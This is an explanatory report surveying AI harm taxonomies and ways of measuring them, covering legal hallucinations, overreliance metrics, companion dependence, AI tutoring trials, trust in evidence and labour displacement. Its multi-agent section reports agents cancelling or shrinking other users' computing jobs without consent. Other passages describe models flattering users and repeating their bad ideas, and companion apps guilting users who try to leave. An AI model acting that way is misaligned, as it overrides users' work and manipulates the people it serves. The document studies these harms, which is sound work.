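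Institutions have responded with rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. But Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Even the output of specialised legal research tools needs checking, since a 2025 article cited by the UNC Law Library found that they gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

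The same person can also face conflicting rules at school and at work. Hicks reports that some law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar AI for most coursework, while 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said in a survey that they used it at work. A student may therefore have to check AI-generated research for the first time when a client already depends on it.

### Counting the errors that people accept

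A simple calculation separates the model's contribution from the user's:

accepted errors = uses × error rate × share of errors accepted unchecked

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. Each system answers a million questions and gets 2% wrong, but professionals review one system's answers while consumers use the other on their own.

| | Professional review | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
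| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors, at a rate of 2% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of errors accepted unchecked | 10% | 70% |
| **Accepted errors** | **2,000** | **14,000** |
| Serious injuries per accepted error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Expected serious injuries** | **20** | **1.4** |

Both systems would get the same score on a capability test. The consumer app produces seven times as many accepted errors, but the professional system does more damage if its average accepted error is more than seven times as harmful. If the professionals are setting drug doses and the consumers are choosing recipes, for example, the professional system may cause far more injuries.

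The share of errors that reviewers accept can also change when the model improves. Suppose the professional system's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the reviewers, who now see fewer mistakes, let 25% of them through instead of 10%. Accepted errors then rise from 2,000 to 2,500. Researchers who study overreliance test whether people really relax in this way by running experiments on users.

Reviewers catch some kinds of error more reliably than others, so a single acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose a million legal answers contain 20,000 errors, half of them fake citations and half real cases that don't support the argument. An automatic lookup might catch every fake citation but none of the misused cases. If lawyers then miss half of the misused cases, 5,000 errors remain. Researchers should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of error and add the results.

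It also leaves out harms that don't require an error, such as an illustrator's lost commissions or a convincing phishing email, and it doesn't distinguish 2,000 unrelated mistakes from one mistake repeated to 2,000 people. A wrong deadline given to 2,000 voters in one district could affect a close election, while 2,000 unrelated errors spread across the country probably would not.

### One agent for each user

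The cases so far involve one system at a time. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when several people's AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, use the same limited resource. They built 77 simulated scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing joint orders or bookings.

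The researchers compared teams, in which each user had a separate agent, with a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone. They chose requests that a current model could handle individually, so that differences would reflect coordination. The table gives results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could exchange messages. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable result.

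| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, one member of each group made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

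The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents in larger teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the joint orders, the user's request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent's working text contained the request by the time of the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. Some agents also cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent. Episodes with this interference usually had higher group scores, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed the users who lost their work.

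Changes to the rules closed some of the gaps, even though the model stayed the same. When the software stopped an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator didn't receive those instructions, so this doesn't show that teams do better than coordinators when both are well instructed.

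The researchers designed these simulations to create competition and used language models to help write the scenarios. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that a real shared workspace may have nobody with the authority to appoint a leader or impose a common rule.

### Effects of many similar outputs

A chatbot can improve a job applicant's cover letter. But if 500 applicants for the same job use one, the employer may receive 500 letters that sound alike and find it harder to tell the applicants apart, even if each letter is good on its own. Weidinger and colleagues place this growing sameness in writing and knowledge at the systemic layer and link it to "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people depend on the same or similar systems.

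Homogenisation is a property of a collection of texts, so no test of a single output can detect it. An evaluator has to compare texts with one another, for example by calculating the average similarity between pairs of texts in a group that wrote with AI and in a group that wrote without it. Greater similarity is not always harmful. Few people would object if all tax forms sounded the same, but a publisher looking for new novelists might object to manuscripts that did.

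Experiments show that AI agents sharing a resource can make the group worse off by responding alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In a group of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

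*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the role of similarity more directly. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. The researchers put a number in each agent's instructions, either the same for the whole group or different for each agent. The model Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when the numbers were the same and 7.25 when they were different. Gemini's average rose from 5.50 to 7.25, but Haiku made the same choice in every condition.

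Across all the Sol groups, agents requested the main option almost equally often, 158 of 216 times with different numbers and 160 with the same number. The improvement came from how those requests were distributed among the groups, so an evaluator who pooled the agents' individual choices would have seen almost no difference. These results are only an analogy for writing, since sameness in prose does not block a road or waste a computing slot, but the evaluator faces a similar problem.

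### Classifications for courts and elections

Some researchers classify problems in a single setting. Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, divides AI's legal mistakes into fake citations, misstated cases, bad law and weak arguments. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), classifies flawed answers to voters as incomplete or unclear, outdated, or inaccurate. Most of these faults would come under "misinformation harms" in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy. The table matches the categories in the two narrower schemes and includes some voting examples from the tests described above.

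| Fault | In a court filing | In an answer to a voter |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A case that doesn't exist | A "Vote by Text" service that doesn't exist |
| Outdated material | A ruling that a court has since overturned | A deadline from an earlier election |
| Real material in the wrong place | A real case that doesn't support the point | Another state's rule |
| Omission | A strong argument missing from the brief | A required step missing from the instructions |

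The legal scheme is useful because Hicks pairs each mistake with a way to catch it. A free online lookup can show that a case doesn't exist, and a "citator", a service that tracks later rulings, can show whether a real case is still good law. Someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a damaging concession. A law firm can't tell from the category "misinformation" which of these checks it needs. Hicks also cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on rulings that courts had set aside, so a drop in fake citations doesn't mean that the other mistakes are becoming rarer.

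The voting scheme helps evaluators separate flawed answers from dangerous ones. ISD found flaws in 29% of responses to a set of general questions in English and considered 12% potentially misleading, roughly the share that were outdated or inaccurate. The Dewey Square Group study found a similar share of outdated or inaccurate answers, 13.9%, but judged that only 5.9% could mislead a voter. The rates of misleading answers therefore differ partly because the researchers applied different standards for what could mislead. They also tested different questions, and ISD chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed, which probably made errors more likely.

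Both schemes sort faults in the system's output, so an evaluator still has to find out what happened to the litigant or voter. Charlotin's database also records who used the AI and what penalty the court imposed, though a penalty is not the same as the client's loss. Neither scheme has a category for a voter who catches a chatbot in several mistakes and then stops believing the election office too.

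## Trust harms: relying too much on outputs and losing trust in information

Taxonomies often group overreliance on AI outputs and loss of trust in public information under trust, but the two harms arise in different ways. *Overreliance* means accepting or depending on a system's outputs more than their quality warrants, as when a voter believes a chatbot's false deadline, so it begins with someone who uses the system. Loss of trust in public information includes doubting reliable sources, as when a voter stops believing the election office. It can affect people who have never used a chatbot, because they know that a video they see could be synthetic.

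### How the schemes divide trust harms

Solaiman and colleagues list the two harms side by side, as "overreliance on outputs" and "trust in media and information". Weidinger and colleagues list "erosion of trust in public information" among misinformation harms but put overreliance under another heading, with manipulation and the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. Slattery and colleagues also separate the two, using one domain for misinformation and another for human-computer interaction.

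The table shows the closest category in each scheme for four cases.

| Case | Solaiman and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor follows one wrong AI diagnosis | Overreliance on outputs | Propagating false beliefs | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Overreliance on outputs | Overreliance | Overreliance and unsafe use |
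| A student's critical thinking declines | No explicit place | Overreliance | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| A court dismisses a real video as synthetic | Trust in media and information | Erosion of trust in public information | Pollution of the information ecosystem |

These schemes use the word "overreliance" to mean different things. Weidinger and colleagues define it as emotional or material dependence, with loss of skill as their example, so a doctor who makes one mistake by trusting an output doesn't clearly qualify. People who reject true evidence fit Slattery and colleagues' category only loosely, since its definition concerns personalised misinformation that confirms what people already believe.

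*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from "overdependence", a pattern in which someone substitutes the system for their own judgement and learning. Either can occur alone. A person who runs every email through a reliable translation tool may depend on it without ever accepting a mistake, and someone may accept a serious mistake the first time they try a chatbot.

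### From a fluent answer to a bad decision

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for code that lets customers log in, and the code contains a security flaw. The answer still sounds fluent and confident, because language models often state false things in the same way as true ones. Ibrahim and colleagues list other features that can make an answer look reliable, including citations, an assertive tone and a human-like manner. Developers reinforce some of these features when they train models on people's ratings of answers, because raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. Models also tend to agree with their users, so if the programmer suggests a bad solution, the model may repeat it and praise it.

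The programmer then has to decide whether to check the code. Checking takes time and effort, and most interfaces don't require it. An employer who treats the tool as an authority also makes checking seem unnecessary. If the programmer accepts the code, the company may release software that an attacker can break into, harming customers who had no part in the decision.

After months of this, the programmer may become worse at reading code and so less likely to notice the next flaw. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk, and they respond to the objection that calculators also weakened a skill without doing much damage. Calculators, they argue, are highly reliable and replace a narrow skill, while language models still make mistakes and people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement. Someone who can no longer evaluate an argument is also less able to notice when the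 model is wrong. This explains why the loss would matter, but not how often it happens.

People can rely on a system without trusting it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. A programmer may distrust a chatbot and still paste in its code because a deadline is an hour away, and a questionnaire about trust would miss that reliance.

Incident records give only a rough idea of how common overreliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database from 2015 to 2025, and counted an entry only if all three labeled it as overreliance. The number of cases rose as companies deployed more AI, but overreliance stayed a fairly steady share of reported incidents, so the increase is weak evidence that people have become more credulous. The count also includes incidents involving other kinds of AI, not only generative systems.

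### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

*Underreliance* is the opposite mistake, in which someone rejects a correct output. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to search for information, defines both in terms of what users accept and reject. An evaluator can turn the definitions into two rates:

overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs shown

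Suppose a user sees 200 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

| Answers | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 14 | 6 | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% overreliance |
| Right | 180 | 153 | 27 | 27 ÷ 180 = 15% underreliance |

The user accepted 167 of the 200 answers, or 83.5%, but caught fewer than a third of the mistakes. An evaluator who reported only the overall acceptance rate would miss this, because 83.5% looks sensible for a system that is right 90% of the time.

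The rates become harder to estimate as systems improve. If only two of the 200 answers were wrong, a single decision would change the overreliance rate by 50 percentage points. Researchers often solve this by planting errors, but participants then see more mistakes than they would in ordinary use and may become more suspicious.

The first rate can also count mistakes that the system didn't cause. A user who already believed the wrong answer would have given it without any help. Researchers who study advice therefore ask for an answer first, show the AI's answer and then ask again. They can count how often people switch to the AI's answer, a measure called the "switch fraction". For numerical estimates they can calculate how far people move:

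weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a journey is 100 kilometres, the AI suggests 200 and the person settles on 160, the estimate has moved 60 of the 100 kilometres towards the AI's suggestion, so the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The researcher still needs the true distance to tell whether the change made the estimate more accurate.

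Ibrahim and colleagues think these methods work poorly for chatbots. A conversation may have no moment at which the user accepts or rejects anything, and an early suggestion can influence everything the user writes afterwards. The user may also take one paragraph of an answer and discard the rest. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives in the final draft and recording whether users click on sources.

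For questions without a correct answer, such as whether to leave a partner, Ibrahim and colleagues propose counting it as overreliance when a user relies on the model and doesn't achieve the desired result. But this would include a job applicant who follows excellent advice and loses to a stronger candidate, so evaluators would need a comparison group that received no advice.

### Experiments on decisions

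Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have wrong answers that come to mind quickly. In a well-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one, chosen at random.

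Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that when participants consulted a chatbot and it was right, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 15 points lower. If these effects held at other error rates, consulting the chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time. A study that reported only average accuracy could therefore show a benefit even if many people accepted wrong answers. These differences may not be due entirely to the chatbot, because participants chose whether to consult it, and those who did may have found the questions harder.

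Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of the experiments, 359 people followed 92.7% of a chatbot's correct advice and 79.8% of its wrong advice. The second figure is the rate of overreliance, while underreliance was 7.3%, the share of correct advice they didn't follow. Participants could barely distinguish good advice from bad, although the questions were short and using the chatbot was optional.

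A third experiment tested whether people would check more carefully if they had a reason to. Half of its 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on whether their answers were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this group rejected 42% of faulty advice, compared with 20% without the incentives. People rarely get such immediate feedback outside a laboratory, since a patient or programmer may not discover a mistake for months.

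Some experiments use tasks closer to everyday work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes one in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it ended up in people's final submissions. Participants could also use a search engine. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the results for 77 people, who answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who relied most on the chatbot tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading. Some people hesitated over the misinformation but then accepted it, so making users doubtful may not be enough to make them check.

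Professional experience reduces overreliance on AI but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

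The suggestions in that experiment were simulated ratings rather than generated text, and the error rate was high. According to the review, it is plausible that fluent language makes people even more likely to accept mistakes, but none of the identified studies tested this directly.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. It compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who did not. If the doctors had copied PreA's assessments, the two sets of notes should have looked different. A program did little better than chance at telling them apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't provide an overreliance rate. The comparison didn't count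 how many wrong assessments the doctors saw and accepted, and a few copied mistakes could go undetected in a large collection of notes.

### Emotional dependence on companion chatbots

The two rates can't measure emotional dependence, because comfort isn't correct or incorrect. Researchers instead look for signs such as distress when a chatbot changes, difficulty stopping use, or a chatbot taking the place of friends and family.

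*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classifies harms that people described in their relationships with AI companions. Emotional dependence appeared alongside harm to the relationship 25 times, the third-highest count in the study. Some users turned to a companion more and more for reassurance. One felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That user may have become dependent on the chatbot, or may have already been lonely before using it. Interviews and messages can show what dependence feels like, but they can't separate these explanations or show how common dependence is.

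The same person can benefit and become dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. An evaluator who measured only loneliness would record a success. The paper also discusses users of the companion app Replika, who felt intense loss when the company changed or ended their chatbot's behaviour. The company's later decision causes this harm, even if the chatbot never gives a bad answer, so testing the model before release couldn't detect it.

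A randomised trial offers a better test of whether companion chatbots are habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial included 183 people, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. But the participants did not choose which activity they were given, and the people at greatest risk may be those who seek out a chatbot and use it for years.

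Design probably matters as well. The same paper summarises an audit of six large companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. Some messages made the user feel guilty, some hinted at what the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back. These messages increased engagement in a sample of the general population. An evaluator can easily find them by repeatedly saying goodbye to the app and reading the replies, but it is much harder to find out whether the extra engagement leads to dependence.

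### AI tutors and the loss of skill

A student who gets better homework marks with AI may have learned more or may only have handed in better work. Researchers need a test without AI to tell which. To show that someone has lost a skill, they also need to know how well the person performed before and how similar people did without AI. Most studies of AI in education include only some of this evidence.

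The November 2026 edition of Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* covers 52 papers with causal evidence, up from 20 in the March edition. The March edition (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found immediate gains while students could use AI but mixed effects when they worked without it.

Several randomised trials from 2026 had mixed results. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied an assistant that instructors added to their courses at the University of Maryland. Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* reports a trial of the company's tutor in Sierra Leone. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* tested tools that instructors designed for their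 classes. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* reports a trial that gave some students in a mathematical proofs course earlier access to AI support.

The table gives most effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.37 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 36th percentile.

| Trial | Students | Effect of access |
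|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | Final grades down 0.37 SD among sections of the same course |
| Tennessee | 18 middle schools | Mathematics up 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Mathematics up 0.26 SD after eight weeks |
| Instructor-designed tools | Classes at 19 universities | Scores on AI-proof exams up 0.32 SD |
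| Proof course | 153 students | Homework up 2.56 points, with no significant difference on an exam without AI |

The Maryland result is the most worrying. Students with the tutor also took part less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, a fall of 0.90 SD. About 74% of their requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while 11% involved practice or test preparation and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on their own work. Students may have used the tutor instead of activities that would have taught them more, but Liu and colleagues say the requests aren't direct evidence that students let the tutor think for them. Across all courses, including those without an exact match, the estimated drop in grades was smaller (0.29 SD) and less certain.

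The Tennessee students probably did not become dependent on the AI tutor, because they seldom used it. The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor may have contributed little to them.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an AI tutor that teachers in Sierra Leone used in class, in lessons they designed. The share of questions seeking direct solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last, whereas growing dependence should have raised it. Google was testing its own product, though it registered its plans in advance. The students who were already stronger at mathematics gained most.

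The proof course comes closest to the pattern people fear, in which students do better work while the AI is available but see no benefit once it is gone. On the exam, the early-access group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, but the uncertainty range ran from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI made these students worse at proofs. Their homework marks had, however, become a poor guide to what they could do alone.

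None of these trials shows that students lost a skill. The Maryland trial found worse results and less participation, which is a harm whatever the explanation, but lower grades can come from learning less during a term rather than from losing a skill. The trial across 19 universities is fairly strong evidence against the claim that AI tutoring must weaken learning, since most of its exams were on paper and supervised.

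Short experiments are also mostly favourable. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI during one learning session raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD), and calculated an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other studies. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on one of the experiment's tests, so some of the gain may not be learning. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. These studies are weak evidence about dependence, because an hour or two with a tutor is too short for a skill to decay.

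The difference between the trials is probably due partly to teaching. In *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, describes AI in education as neither "all good" nor "all bad". Liu also studied Goblins, a mathematics tutor, in Arizona, where teachers assigned the problems. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. That study wasn't randomised, so the keener students may simply have practised more.

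### When people stop believing real evidence

Generative AI can lead people to believe fake videos, but it can also lead them to dismiss real ones, which is a different harm and doesn't require anyone to make a fake. Once people know that software can produce convincing recordings, anyone caught on camera can say that the recording is synthetic. The claim doesn't have to convince everyone, since creating doubt may be enough in a criminal trial, for example.

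Weidinger and colleagues give the example of someone in court dismissing real footage, such as evidence of a human rights violation, as synthetic. Their list of harms marks whether each example had already occurred or was only anticipated, and they cite references of both kinds for this one. They separate this loss of trust from "pollution of the information ecosystem", in which synthetic or inaccurate material fills shared sources such as Wikimedia, Wikipedia's parent project. Pollution can cause distrust, but each can also occur alone, as when readers trust an encyclopaedia that has become less accurate or stop trusting one that hasn't changed.

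Synthetic text creates similar problems. Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which misinformation written by language models was harder to detect than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. Software that tries to detect machine-written text often wrongly flags the work of people writing in a second language. Genuine essays can therefore be dismissed as fake, just as genuine videos can, and students may have to prove that they wrote their own work.

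The two error rates for chatbot answers also apply to recordings. In an example with invented figures, people see 1,000 real recordings and 50 fakes, before and after a campaign that warns them about synthetic video.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes believed | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Real recordings dismissed | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

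The warning prevents ten deceptions but causes 200 people to dismiss something true. If an evaluator tested only the fakes, the warning would look like a success. Whether it was worthwhile depends on what the recordings contained, since one fake emergency broadcast could do more harm than many people disbelieving real holiday videos. But real recordings usually outnumber fakes in ordinary life, so even a small rise in general suspicion can lead people to dismiss many real ones.

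Solaiman and colleagues cite loss of trust in mainstream news as one possible effect of AI-generated misinformation. They suggest surveying people in several countries repeatedly to find out whether trust is falling. The questions could cover trust in AI outputs, the companies that build the systems, and the media in general. For cloned voices, researchers could also ask how much people trust the person whose voice was copied, or the institution that person represents.

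It would still be hard to tell from a survey why trust had fallen. Trust in a newspaper may fall because of synthetic content, a political dispute or the newspaper's own mistakes. Some lost trust is also deserved, and a taxonomy that counts every decline as harm would include readers who rightly stop trusting an unreliable source. An experiment can avoid both problems by showing people recordings whose origin the researchers know. Half the participants could first hear the person in the recording claim that it is fake. If this half dismisses more of the real recordings than the other half, the denial caused the difference.

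AI assistants can also damage trust in the sources they cite. If an assistant attributes a false statement to a newspaper, a reader who spots the mistake may blame the newspaper but still trust the assistant. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which people who used ChatGPT reported higher trust than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. Someone could therefore trust assistants too much while trusting publishers too little.

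People may also react badly to knowing that AI was involved. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, reports from a review of research that students' motivation can suffer when they know their teachers used AI. This is a problem for disclosure rules such as the European Union AI Act's requirement to label some AI-generated content. Labels help people who want to know where content came from, but they could also make people discount accurate material, and a missing label doesn't prove that a recording is real. Solaiman and colleagues note that users can get around watermarks (hidden signals in generated content) and that detection becomes less accurate as AI improves.

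### The cost of too little trust

Warnings about overreliance can do harm if they persuade people to ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those using only conventional resources, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without access to it.

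The scores don't prove that doctors relied too little on the model, though people often read them as evidence of this underreliance. Some doctors may have rejected correct answers, while others may have asked the model less useful questions and never seen the answers that led to its high score. To calculate an underreliance rate, researchers would need to know which correct suggestions each doctor saw. Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's job, such as noticing that a patient is confused.

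The earlier example of 200 answers shows that selective distrust can lead to more mistakes than accepting every answer. If all the questions have yes-or-no answers, the user ends up right on the 153 correct answers they accepted and the 6 wrong ones they rejected, for a total of 159, or 79.5%. If they had accepted everything, they would have been right 180 times, or 90%, even though their overreliance rate would have been 100%.

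Even so, blind acceptance isn't necessarily the better policy. A user who accepts everything accepts 20 wrong answers, while the selective user accepts only 14 but also rejects 27 correct ones. Being selective is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than four and a half times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. For a restaurant recommendation it probably doesn't. For a drug dose it easily could, because a patient who rejects correct advice may only have to call a pharmacist, while one who takes a wrong dose may end up in hospital. In an emergency, though, the delay from rejecting correct advice could be just as dangerous.

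Ibrahim and colleagues accept that underreliance wastes the benefits of a good system, but they don't expect overreliance to disappear as models improve, because the remaining mistakes may be more convincing. They suggest adding an extra click or a disclaimer before important decisions, and training models to express uncertainty. An extra click applies to every answer, so it can make people reject correct answers along with wrong ones. Expressions of uncertainty can work better, but only if they appear more often when the model is wrong. For fact-checking, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests explaining the source of the uncertainty, such as an inconsistency in the AI's output, so that the reader knows what to check.

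## Labour harms: displacement, worse jobs and devalued creative work

Labour harms often arise because a system works well enough for the person paying for it, unlike harms from overreliance on a wrong answer. Solaiman and colleagues put these harms, except those from data labelling, under labour and creativity. Slattery and colleagues group falling job quality with inequality and give the devaluation of human effort its own subdomain. Both schemes combine harms that an evaluator has to measure in different ways.

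| Harm | What happens to an illustrator | What an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Clients stop commissioning pictures | Jobs, hours and commissions |
| Lower pay or a worse job | Clients pay less, and only for corrections to generated pictures | Pay, working hours and satisfaction |
| Devaluation of human work | Buyers care less whether a person drew the picture | What people say about human-made work and will pay for it |
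| Unlicensed use | A developer trains a model on the pictures without permission | The contents of training data, and licences |

Each of these harms can occur without the others. An illustrator may have more work than ever even after a developer has copied their pictures, and another may lose every client to a model trained only on licensed pictures.

### From an exposed task to a lost job

*Labour displacement* is the loss of jobs, hours or commissions because a system does work that people used to do. Even if a language model can draft replies to customers' complaints, several things have to happen before a call-centre worker loses a job as a result.

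| Step | At the call centre | How the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Task exposure | A model can greatly speed up the writing of replies | Replies are a small part of the job |
| Adoption | The company buys the tool and staff use it | Cost, rules or distrust keep it out |
| Substitution or assistance | The tool answers customers itself | It only helps staff, who spend the saved time on other work |
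| Changed demand | The company needs fewer hours of human work | Faster service brings in more customers |
| Adjustment | The company hires less, cuts pay or lays people off | It moves people to new tasks |

AI adoption is well under way but uneven. In a US Census Bureau survey, 25.0% of American workplaces used AI, but in computing and publishing more than 60% did, according to a Goldman Sachs summary reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Employers also influence how much their staff use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. About 40% of those whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, compared with 93% of those whose employers encouraged use and supplied both tools and training.

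Using generative AI at work often doesn't lead to workers being replaced. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. Some users, including about 17% of those in workplaces that promoted chatbots, had also taken on new tasks, such as checking AI outputs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

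If a system does replace some human work, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy:

hours of human work = units sold × hours per unit

Say a studio sells 100 illustrations a month and each takes ten hours, or 1,000 hours in total. An image generator cuts the time per illustration to five hours. If the studio still sells 100 illustrations, it needs only 500 hours of work. If lower prices bring in 200 orders, it needs 1,000 hours again, and at 250 orders it needs 1,250 hours and may have to hire.

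Adopting AI can affect workers in the same firm in opposite ways. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) divides the resulting change in a firm's demand for labour into a productivity effect across the whole firm and a change in the tasks left for each type of worker. A growing studio could therefore need more salespeople and fewer illustrators.

Companies may also delay the last step, layoffs. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In its outlook for 2027, Goldman expects AI displacement to have a larger impact only in later years (Cameron 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). A year with few layoffs is therefore weak evidence that AI has replaced little work.

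### Calculating task exposure

*Task exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that a system could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Many employment studies use a measure from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, an American database that breaks occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result.

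A task counts as directly exposed if the model alone could save that much time. Other tasks would need extra software built around the model, such as a program that lets it search a company's files. Eloundou and colleagues calculated exposure in three ways, which differ only in the weight *w* they give to tasks of this kind:

exposure = (tasks the model alone speeds up + *w* × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

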